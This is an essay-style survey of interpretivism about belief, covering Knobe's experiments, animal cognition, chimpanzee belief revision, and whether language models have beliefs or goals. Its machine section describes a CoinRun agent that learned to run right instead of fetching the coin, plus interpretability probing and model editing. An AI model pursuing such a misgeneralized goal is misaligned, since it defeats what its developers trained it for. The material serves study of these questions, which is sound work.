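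The chairman foresaw the effect on the environment in both stories and didn't care about it in either. Yet 82 per cent of those who read about the harm said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the help said that he did *not* help it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, 70 per cent said that he didn't move them out of danger intentionally.

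Participants also rated how much blame or praise each man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame for the bad effects averaged 4.8, and praise for the good ones only 1.4. Knobe suggested that people may call a side effect intentional because they want to blame someone for it, which would explain why participants called the bad effects intentional more often than the good ones. The blame and praise ratings were correlated with judgements about intention, but a correlation can't show which judgement came first.

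Other experimenters have found the asymmetry with different stories and in different languages. They have also found it for belief, which matters more for Davidson. People are more willing to say that the chairman believed the program would harm the environment than that he believed it would help, even though the vice-president told him so just as plainly in both versions. This difference did not appear in every story, and the size of such effects depends on the question. When participants had to answer yes or no about what the chairman *knew*, 68 per cent said that he knew about the harm and 16 per cent said that he knew about the help.

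The assumption that people act efficiently can't explain these differences, since both chairmen took the same step towards the same profit. Moral values seem to affect what people say about other minds, but Davidson and McDowell were concerned with rationality, and the two chairmen seem equally rational.

A follower of Davidson might still appeal to rationality to explain why the harm looks more deliberate than the help. Harm to the environment is a reason not to start the program, and the chairman went ahead in spite of it. Help is a reason in favour, which he didn't need because he already had another. If we interpret people on the assumption that they are lovers of the good, we will expect them to notice and weigh reasons against what they do, so ignoring one will seem more revealing than ignoring a reason in favour. This explanation is less convincing for belief, because the chairman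 has equally good evidence of what will happen in both stories.

It is also unclear whether the participants were using their concepts well. Adams and Steadman accepted Knobe's finding about ordinary language but had doubts about relying on how people use such terms. Perhaps people say that the chairman acted intentionally because denying it would sound like an excuse. The asymmetry is also much smaller when people judge their own side effects instead of someone else's. Rey could treat the effect as a bias that psychologists should avoid in their own work. Knobe wrote in 2003 that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". His experiments show that values influence attributions, but not that attributions are correct only relative to values.

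### Curry's dilemma

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, asks what interpretivists should conclude if people attribute attitudes by many different standards. Interpretivists have to say what makes an interpretation correct. Davidson held that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the person as intelligible as possible. Dennett holds that it is the one that makes her behaviour as predictable as possible. Bruno Mölder has proposed that it is the one ordinary members of the community would give if they had the evidence.

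Curry thinks Schroeder missed how norms enter Davidson's theory. Davidson didn't need to say that believers ought to be rational. He held that interpreters ought to make people intelligible, and that what people believe depends on how others ought to interpret them. On this reading, the aim of making someone intelligible is built into attributing beliefs and isn't just a goal that some interpreters happen to have. This gives Davidson a norm with some force, but his theory then depends on his being right about why people attribute beliefs.

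Curry argues that people attribute beliefs to judge one another, to keep one another in line and to look good in front of their friends, as well as to understand and predict one another. He argues that how they attribute beliefs also varies, citing research suggesting that members of collectivist cultures are less likely to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots, and that people have more nuanced ideas about the beliefs of their own group than about those of outsiders.

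He illustrates the problem with a Catholic parishioner who never misses mass and recites the creed, but says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her priest says that she believes in the resurrection, because he regards taking a thoughtful part in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief. The deacon takes her doubts at face value and says that she doesn't. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. According to Curry, interpretivists can respond in either of two ways:

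- They can deny that any norm of interpretation is part of what belief is. The parishioner then has a belief relative to an interpreter if her dispositions match that interpreter's model of the belief. A match is simply a match, and nobody ought to use one model and not another.
- They can keep such norms but let them vary with the purpose of the attribution. If the deacon wants to predict what she will ask at Bible study and the priest wants to hold his parish together, each may be right by the norm that applies to him.

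Either way, there may be no single answer to whether she believes in the resurrection. Curry prefers to give up the norms. He compares the priest and the deacon to a person and a bear who see a raspberry as different shades of red, neither of them mistaken. One way of seeing may be more useful for finding raspberries, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

The evidence about purposes and cultures doesn't require interpretivists to make this choice. People also measure temperature for many purposes, and some do it badly, but we don't conclude that there are many temperatures. Davidson could say that the priest, the deacon or both have misjudged her. Curry replies that neither has missed any fact about her, which is a strong point against Davidson if the example is possible. But he also allows that if the two men described her in more detail, they might agree that she has a sceptical but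 reverent attitude to the resurrection. Their dispute may then be about whether to *call* that attitude belief, and Davidson could accept that our words for attitudes have vague boundaries.

Curry also concedes that some standards are more basic than others. A priest who counted people as believers for supporting the right football team would not have a model of belief at all. Curry says models of belief work best when they pick out ways of acting that would achieve a person's goals if the world were as she takes it to be. Adults in the maze experiments seem to have relied on a simple form of this idea. Curry thinks that social pressures and evolution have given us such models, and that no norm makes them compulsory. Davidson would say that without them we wouldn't be attributing beliefs, and he and Curry could disagree about this even if they agreed about how people actually interpret one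 another.

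## What the thesis implies for animals

Many animals would count as having beliefs if it were enough to behave in ways that make sense in light of beliefs and desires. *Davidson on Believers* points out that biologists who apply decision theory to foraging find that animals often choose almost as well as possible. Davidson's music students did worse when choosing among classical records. Yet he denied that dogs, chimpanzees or any other creatures without language have beliefs. Requiring believers to be largely rational doesn't exclude these animals, so he needed a separate argument.

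### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson took his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who used it to argue that dogs think. A dog chases a neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so he runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

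Davidson asked what exactly the dog thinks. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Ana could believe that the cat was in the oak without believing that it was in the oldest tree, and we could find this out by asking her. Nothing the dog does shows whether it has one thought without the other. Davidson also doubted that a dog could think of something as a tree at all, since Ana's thoughts about trees depend on many others, such as that trees grow and burn.

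*Davidson on Believers* replies that even if every belief has a definite content, and sentences do too, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs. It also isn't obvious that all human beliefs have definite contents. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, gives a more constructive answer, based on Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations with temperature scales. English draws finer distinctions than a dog does, so "The cat is up the oak" and "The thing I was chasing is up there" may describe a single coarser belief equally well. Hans-Johann Glock also defends an intermediate view, on which animals can have thoughts simple enough to show in their behavior.

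A coarse belief can still be false and still explain behaviour. We can't say the dog believes the cat is in the maple, because then he would be barking at the maple. So Davidson's question shows that our words describe the dog's belief only roughly, not that he has no belief.

### From belief to language

Davidson's main argument, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), doesn't depend on how precise the dog's thoughts are. It runs roughly as follows:

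1. A creature with any attitudes at all must have beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief must grasp the difference between true and false beliefs.
4. Only a creature with a language can grasp that difference.
5. So only a creature with a language has any attitudes.

Davidson explained the third step by imagining that he believed he had a coin in his pocket and was surprised to find that he didn't. He would then realise that his earlier belief was wrong, which requires the idea of a world that doesn't depend on his beliefs.

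The fourth step is harder to defend. People who talk to each other need the idea of a mistake, as Ana did when she decided that the farmer had taken the sound of a hose for rain. This suggests that having a language is enough to grasp the difference between true and false, but Davidson had to show that it is also necessary. He admitted that he had no proof and offered an analogy. A man bolted to the ground could see which direction a tree was in, but he couldn't make sense of the question of how far away it was. If he could move, he could look at the tree from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thought that a creature likewise needs a second point of view before it can make sense of being wrong, and that only another speaker can provide one.

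Ludwig describes two other ways to get a second point of view. In the first, a person on her own thinks she sees a man on a hillside, walks closer for two minutes and finds a small, withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she has a use for the idea that she was wrong, even with nobody to talk to. The second is to notice a mistake made by a creature with no language, as the people at the window do. Davidson can't dismiss this case by saying that dogs have no beliefs, because that is what he was trying to prove.

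### Triangulation

From 1991 Davidson also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. Suppose a creature goes into a certain state whenever it sees a cow. The cow causes the state, but so do the light travelling from the cow, the stimulation of the creature's eyes and whatever brought cows into existence. Davidson held that if the creature is alone, nothing determines which of these causes the state is about. Now suppose a second creature responds to the cow in a similar way, and each creature responds to the other's responses. If we trace the causes of both creatures' responses to the cow back, they meet at the cow, and Davidson took the place where they meet to be what both creatures are thinking about.

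Animals can meet some of Davidson's conditions for thought. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of two lions watching the same gazelle. Davidson considered this kind of interaction necessary for thought but not sufficient, because thinkers must also communicate in a language.

Ludwig doubts that the causes of two people's responses meet at only one place. Two people on a sofa see something on the television news and exclaim at the same moment. The causes they share include the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable, the distant event and, ultimately, the Big Bang. If we pick the nearest shared cause, we wrongly conclude that they are thinking about light. So adding a second person doesn't solve the problem of identifying which cause a thought is about, which already arose with one person.

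Ludwig thinks Verheggen has a better version of the argument. On her account, the two viewers settle what they are thinking about by classifying the cause in the same way, and they can do this only if they already grasp the difference between being right and being wrong. Ludwig still finds the argument circular. It assumes that facts open to any interpreter determine what a creature thinks. Davidson defended that assumption by saying that language is public and that we can't attribute thoughts without interpreting speech, but this defense takes for granted that thought requires language.

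Even if thought does require a second creature, *Davidson on Believers* suggests that acting together could serve as well as talking. It also argues that triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an independent world, since I must already take the other creature to be part of that world before I can compare its responses with mine.

### Being wrong and knowing that one is wrong

The weakest step in the argument is the second, from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. In a passage Lynch quotes, Davidson allowed that a sunflower makes a mistake if it turns towards an artificial light, but he said we don't attribute a belief to it because it can't *think* that it has made a mistake.

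Another explanation of why sunflowers have no beliefs is that a sunflower's turning doesn't depend on anything it wants or has learned. The dog goes to the oak because he wants the cat, and he would leave if he saw it in the maple. His state fits the kind of pattern that Davidson's interpreters look for. It is also subject to a standard, because it is correct only if the cat is in the oak. The dog needs a thought about a cat and a tree to be subject to this standard, but he would need a thought about one of his own thoughts to understand that he is subject to it. Davidson assumed that nobody can have the first kind of thought without the second, and Lynch notes that McDowell would agree with him.

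Philosophers who explain misrepresentation by selected functions reject this assumption. The frog's signal can be wrong about a fly even though the frog has no idea that signals can be wrong. The dog's belief can likewise have the function of guiding him to the cat and fail to do so.

Evidence about children also counts against the argument. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe it. But until about the age of four, children fail the standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief. *Davidson on Believers* argues that if children lack the concept of belief until they pass these tests, then younger children have beliefs without the concept, and the second step is false. Some psychologists think that the tests demand too much and that infants understand false beliefs before they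 can talk. If they are right, the fourth step is false instead.

Davidson may have meant something simpler than what these tests measure, namely an understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. He proposed surprise as the sign of it. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. If they were surprised in Davidson's sense, they had the concept of belief before they had language. He could reply that they were merely startled and had no thoughts about their own expectations. But then infants can have false expectations without thinking about them, and he would have to explain why they can't have false beliefs in the same way.

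### McDowell on dogs, infants and impaired adults

McDowell concedes more to animals than Davidson did. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, quotes McDowell's remark that he "would not dream of suggesting" that a dog sees only patterns of colour and not objects. But he denies that animals have experience in the special sense in which what someone sees can be her reason for believing something. When Ana sees a cat run towards an oak, she can ask whether this is a good reason to think the cat climbed it. A dog can see the same thing and act on it, but it can't ask that question.

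McDowell says he denies animals only the solution to a problem they don't have. The problem is how people can be free to make up their minds and still be answerable to the world, and dogs don't make up their minds in that way. But his concession covers only what the dog perceives. There is no cat in the oak for the dog to perceive, so something else must explain why he barks there. McDowell could attribute the barking to a state simpler than belief, but he would then need to explain how that state differs from a simple belief.

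The same question arises about infants. McDowell can say that they are developing into people who respond to reasons as such, but they reach for hidden toys long before then. Tumulty is more concerned with people who never acquire language because of a severe cognitive impairment. McDowell links experience to capacities that people typically exercise in making judgements, so it is hard for him to attribute experience to someone who makes no reasonable judgements. Davidson's view is harsher because it seems to imply that such a person has no thoughts at all. Tumulty says that both philosophers seem forced to treat our ordinary understanding of these people as mistaken.

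Tumulty argues that it would not help McDowell to appeal to the importance he gives to human social life, even though impaired people share in much of it and animals don't. Her objection shows how much he asks us to give up, though it doesn't prove him wrong. If a woman who can't speak looks for her cup where she last saw it, we explain this exactly as we would in anyone else.

Separating concepts from words leads to a less drastic view. In *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, Temple (2017) traces part of McDowell's position to an assumption McDowell shares with Brandom, that having a concept means having mastered the use of a word. Temple borrows a broader account from Elisabeth Camp, who holds that a creature has concepts if it can recombine its representations systematically and without prompting. A dog might qualify if it could think of the cat in the oak, the cat in the maple, and a squirrel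 in either. Temple places the ability to think about one's own thinking at a later stage, so a creature could have concepts before it could assess its reasons.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Experiments with apes bear on whether any animal reaches that later stage. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees give up a belief when they get better evidence against it. Experimenters hid food in one of two boxes. In one condition, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and chose a box, then saw food through a glass pane in the other box and chose again. In the other condition, it saw the food first and heard the rattle second.

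The chimpanzees switched more often when the weaker evidence came first. If they had simply followed the latest clue, the order would have made no difference. A second experiment had the same result with traces of food as the weaker evidence and a rattle as the stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk about this research, reports that there were 15 animals and that differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), rational choices were two or three times as common as other choices across five experiments.

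The rattle was the weaker evidence in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so the chimpanzees didn't treat sounds as always weak. But the first rattle came from a piece of wood and the second from a capsule of peanuts, according to a description of the procedure reproduced in Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025). Even if the sounds had been the same, a fixed ranking of sight above sound and sound above traces would explain both results. A chimpanzee could give each box a score and go to the box with the higher one. It would need beliefs about where the food was, or something very like them, but no beliefs about its beliefs.

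A more revealing experiment in the 2026 summary tested 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a transparent screen. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. Chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the picture or the stone, which removed the reason for their first choice without giving them any direct evidence about the other box.

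Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "metacognitively", that is, by thinking about their own thinking. The experiment with the stone is the best support for this, but it doesn't settle the question. A chimpanzee might just infer that the stone made the noise, and so become less confident that there is food in the box, without thinking about any of its beliefs.

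In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) tested uncertainty more directly. After a chimpanzee had chosen one of two cups, they offered to swap its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Here too, they may have been judging their own knowledge or how likely the food was to be in the cup they had chosen.

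Both readings are a problem for Davidson. If the chimpanzees were thinking about their beliefs, they have the concept of belief without language, contrary to the fourth step of his argument. If they were thinking only about food and boxes, they seem to have beliefs that they revise for good reasons, contrary to the second step. Davidson could reply that they have no beliefs and only discriminate between situations in a complicated way. But he held that the best interpretation of a creature's behaviour determines what it believes, and it is hard to describe what these animals do without mentioning where they think the food is.

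McDowell could accept the results more easily. He could say that the stone is a reason to change boxes, and that the chimpanzee responds to it without understanding it as a reason. On Ludwig's view or Glock's, we would expect these results from animals with simple beliefs, whether or not the animals can reflect on those beliefs. The results also fit Davidson's claim that believers are largely rational, which someone can accept while rejecting what he said about language.

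Not all animals have done so well. *Nonverbal Rationality?* reports tests in which dogs, pigs and two-year-old children had two informants, one of them unreliable. The subjects became less willing to follow either informant, not just the unreliable one. They may have treated the two as a single source. Since the children did this too, the result doesn't separate humans from other animals.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement matters more to humans, as Davidson's account of triangulation might lead us to expect. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which lenses made rewards in two boxes look larger or smaller from different sides. When a second look conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds peeked in from above to check, but three-year-olds didn't. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages tended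 to check, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. The three-year-olds thus responded to another person's point of view but not yet to a conflict between two views of their own, while the apes did the opposite, much like Ludwig's walker on the hillside. The 2026 summary reports that chimpanzees did take account of a competitor's choice when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none, though the statistical support was much weaker than in the other experiments.

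## What the thesis implies for machines

Because animals have no language, Davidson denied that they have beliefs. Computer programs can answer questions in fluent English, but they may have had no contact with the things their sentences are about, and Davidson thought such contact mattered just as much as language. Dennett required neither, as long as attributing beliefs to a machine helps people predict what it will do.

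### Playing against a chess computer

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess computer. He noted that the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. The move an opponent should expect depends on the goals and information she attributes to the machine. Suppose Ana leaves a bishop undefended. If the machine is trying to win and has registered where the pieces are, it should take the bishop. But if it also has information that Ana can't see four moves ahead, it may do better to ignore the bishop and prepare a longer attack.

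Dennett didn't claim that the machine really has beliefs. Ana will predict the same move whether she talks about its beliefs or its store of information. But he insisted that having information, in the sense that matters here, is more than storing it. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read has its information in one sense, but can't use it to decide anything.

Dennett also held that attributing beliefs to a thing leaves open how it works inside. Stich reports his example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave as a woman called Mary would. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's are quite different. According to Dennett, we can attribute to both robots any belief we attribute to Mary, since the attributions predict their actions equally well.

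### What Turing's test leaves out

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer could think if an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, couldn't tell which was which. In *Turing's Test*, Davidson (1990) objected that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that the interrogator can't find out whether it does.

Suppose Ana types "Is it raining?" and the computer replies "Yes, heavily". The reply is good English, but that shows only that the computer has a grammar. When Ana worked out what the farmer meant by "dorvu", she could see the rain as well as hear the word. In Turing's test she sees only text, so she can't connect the computer's words with anything that causes them. Davidson did not object to judging the computer from the outside, but he complained that Turing let the interrogator observe too little.

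Davidson thought words get their meaning from a history of dealing with objects and other speakers, so better evidence wouldn't be enough. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact replica of him. The replica would talk just as he did, but Davidson held that its words would mean nothing, since it had never learned them from anyone or applied them to anything.

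Davidson's requirement that a thinker have a history of contact with the world is harder to apply to computers than to people. Suppose engineers let a robot spend years among people and umbrellas, then copy its program into a new robot. The new robot has no history of its own, but its states exist because of the first robot's contact with the world, so they did not arise by accident, as Swampman's did. Davidson would have to say whether a machine can inherit another machine's history.

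In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski calls Davidson's reasoning "entirely fallacious". He grants that some thoughts require causal contact with what they are about. But even if Ana couldn't think about a particular neighbour without such contact, it doesn't follow that nobody could think about prime numbers without it. Davidson might reply that thoughts about numbers depend on many other thoughts, some of them about things we can see and touch. That reply relies on his holism, and Kuczynski's example still shows that we can't infer that all thoughts require contact just because some do.

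### Four criteria for a belief

Davidson wrote before large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, existed. A language model splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for every possible next piece. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting the numbers that govern its calculations to improve its predictions. Then they usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

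In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that some philosophers attribute language models' success to humanlike abilities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace this disagreement to older ones about what language and thought are.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would have to be true inside a language model for it to have something like beliefs. They explain why Davidson's methods from the 1950s don't help. An experimenter can find out which of two events a student thinks is more likely by asking him to choose between a dollar if one happens and a dollar if the other does. A language model can't collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care about money. But unlike a psychologist studying a student, researchers can read every number inside the model, change any of them and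 run it again from the same starting point.

So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Researchers search for one with a probe, a separate program that sees only some of the model's internal numbers while it processes a sentence. A marker is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** It mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
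- **Coherence.** It respects logic and probability, covers combinations such as "P and Q", and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities or numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in producing its answers.

A probe can be accurate on one set of sentences without detecting what a model believes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On one set of common facts, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. The probes had detected some feature that happened to go with truth in the original sentences. The models may still have had beliefs that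 the probes missed.

To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy walk. It chooses the umbrella. A researcher then alters its internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it chooses the newspaper, which at least gives some protection. If the answer changes in this way, the marker was guiding the choice, much as Ana's belief guides hers.

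### Which criteria require rationality

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, coherence restates Davidson's requirement most directly. They cite his view that isolated states that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs. They don't require perfect coherence, since people don't achieve it either.

Accuracy corresponds to the other half of the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to look for true beliefs. Rationality doesn't require accuracy. If developers trained a model only on false statements, it might reason well from them and still be wrong about almost everything. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reject this mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

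Use requires a little practical rationality, because a belief has to affect behaviour in a way that makes sense. But what makes sense depends on the model's goals, and even a model that aims to deceive Ana does better with true beliefs about the weather. Uniformity makes a marker of truth easier for researchers to find, but it has nothing to do with rationality, since a thinker might record different kinds of truth in different ways. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a model seemed to mark truth differently in positive and negated sentences about cities.

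These criteria do not imply that a model *ought* to be accurate or coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein defend them as conditions under which it is useful to speak of beliefs, so Schroeder could accept all four as a scheme for classifying systems. The criteria support Davidson's claim that believers must be largely rational, but not the claim that rationality brings obligations.

### Logging a machine's thoughts

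Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. He argues that identifying a system's active concepts isn't enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He adds that an explanation also needs to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started differs from having the goal of starting one.

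Chalmers presents this as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter worked from behaviour, whereas Lewis started from all the physical facts about his imaginary subject, Karl. Chalmers would start from the computational facts about a machine, such as its structure, internal numbers and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis could only imagine having complete information about Karl, but engineers can get nearly complete information about a computer program.

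The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, or keeping a record of a system's thoughts. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. No log could list every thought, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or Paris is in France, and endlessly many similar things. Chalmers suggests recording only the thoughts that are active or important.

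To decide what to write in the log, researchers need a theory of content. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that what a state represents depends on what it carries information about, and the other is that it depends on how the system uses the state. Neander and Millikan disagreed about the frog in roughly this way. The best experiments combine the two ideas. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used a probe to read from its internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity that seemed to represent a black piece to represent a white one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there.

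A 2022 experiment shows how such evidence can fall short. Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and gave travel advice to match. But Chalmers notes that the change didn't seem to work in the other direction, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would surely make that connection. The altered state met the requirement of coherence in part, so perhaps it was a belief only to some degree.

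Chalmers accepts that machine psychology may differ greatly from ours, but he keeps one rational principle, that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. He thinks this tendency is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. The principle is much weaker than Davidson's requirement, and even a thermostat meets something like it. Chalmers allows that a thermostat has goals and representations in a broad sense, though perhaps no beliefs.

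### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers borrows interpretivism's definition of belief without endorsing it as an account of belief. A system has a *quasi-belief* that it will rain if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it will rain. Chalmers defines quasi-desires in the same way. Interpretivists will say that quasi-beliefs are simply beliefs, but others can use the term without accepting that claim.

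The term lets people discuss what a chatbot will do without first settling what a mind is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that it only postpones the question. One could say that ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turned people's remarks into questions, quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon suspects that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and thinks philosophers must eventually say whether a model has real beliefs.

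Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. Thousands of people may use one language model at once, and it may tell Ana that a bridge is open and her sister that it is closed. If we interpret the model as a whole, it contradicts itself. Chalmers prefers to interpret a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, so that Ana and her sister are talking to different entities, each of which may be coherent.

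The choice of what counts as one thinker affects whether a system meets Davidson's requirement. An interpreter could make any muddled thinker look rational by dividing him into enough coherent parts, so interpretivists need a principled way to make that choice. Shared memory is a reasonable basis, because information from early in a conversation can affect what comes later.

### The case against attributing beliefs

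In 2022 Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the resulting system succeeds. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so. Likewise, a model might predict text well by keeping track of what is true. This reply shows that training to predict text doesn't rule out beliefs, but it gives no evidence that a model has any.

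*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a more fundamental argument:

1. Any expression has many possible interpretations, and only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which is correct.
2. A model trained only on text has no information about the things that words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them.
3. So its outputs have no meaning.

If this is right, the model's sentences are not evidence of what it believes. Ana can learn something from "Yes, heavily" as she might from a pattern of clouds, but no one has told her anything.

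The second step is more doubtful. People who had seen rain wrote most of the text the model learned from, so its use of "rain" depends on rain, if only through them. Ana can also refer to a country she knows only from books. Unlike the model, she has had plenty of contact with other things, which she can use to make sense of the books, and Davidson would say this difference is decisive. But the argument doesn't apply in the same way to a model that also learns from images or receives input from sensors.

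Other critics, such as DeVita in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argue that interpretivism itself attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. If an account counts a system as a believer whenever we can usefully describe it in mental terms, the fact that language models qualify shows very little. An interpretivist can make the test stricter by requiring a large, varied pattern of attitudes, but advanced models might pass that too. If they do, a critic who still denies that they have beliefs must point to something other than their behaviour.

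Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains people's natural tendency to talk about what a chatbot thinks as make-believe, which needn't be foolish or idle. Mallory connects chatbots with scientific instruments, and we can learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing it believes anything. So the usefulness of talking about a model's beliefs doesn't settle whether it has them. Dennett would ask what more a model needs to be a believer if we can predict everything it does by treating it as one.

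A further difficulty is that a model may answer a question differently when it is reworded. Chalmers replies that people are often in two minds as well, and that models answer many questions consistently. Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether a language model has goals as well as beliefs depends crucially on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to achieve something. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

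### The agent that ran to the right

A game-playing program shows why goals are hard to identify. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used rewards to train an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

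| The agent's goal | It runs right, and the coin is at the end | It runs right, and the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| To get the coin | Success | Mistake |
| To reach the right-hand end | Success | Success |

Nobody could have told from watching the agent in training whether its goal was to run right or to get coins, since everything that served one goal also served the other. Fodor raised the same problem about the frog, whose signal indicated both flies and small dark moving things. Appealing to selected functions doesn't solve the problem here either, because training strengthened both tendencies at once.

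An interpretivist can say that the agent's dispositions settled the matter before anyone moved the coin, since it would already have run past a coin in the middle of a level. But that disposition also fits other readings. Perhaps the agent wants the coin and wrongly believes that coins are at the right-hand end, just as someone who says "dorvu" on a dry day may have a false belief about the weather. This reading is less attractive if the agent runs past a coin in plain view, because we would then also have to suppose that it doesn't recognise coins. Examining the agent's internal workings could help by showing whether anything in them responds to the coin and affects where the agent runs.

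### Measuring how well a goal fits

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formal measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It asks how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The full version covers long series of decisions, but for a single choice among n actions it comes to this:

G(U) = the highest value, over all β, of [average of log₂ P(a)] + log₂ n

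Here U is a utility function that scores each action by how well it serves the goal. P(a) is the predicted probability of the action the system actually takes, and is proportional to e^(βU(a)). β measures how strongly the system favours actions with higher scores. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and if it is large, the system almost always picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose an agent at a fork goes right nine times out of ten. If the coin is always on the right, both "get the coin" and "go right" let us predict the right turn with a probability of 0.9:

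G = 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.53

The highest possible score for a choice between two actions is 1, so both goals predict the agent's choices fairly well and to the same degree. Suppose the experimenter then puts the coin on the left half the time and the agent still goes right nine times out of ten. "Go right" still scores 0.53, but "get the coin" scores 0, because the agent now heads for the coin only half the time and that goal predicts its choices no better than guessing.

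Like inverse planning, this makes Dennett's idea precise by measuring how useful it is to attribute a goal. But it tests only the goals that someone has thought of, and these must be limited in some way, because any behaviour fits the goal of doing exactly what the system does. The measure can also fail to distinguish an agent with a strange goal from one with a false belief, since both may do the same thing.

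### Do language models have consistent preferences?

With language models, researchers can simply ask. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. They then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. Since a model may answer differently each time, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and used a formula from the psychologist Louis Thurstone for the chance of choosing x over y:

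P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half.

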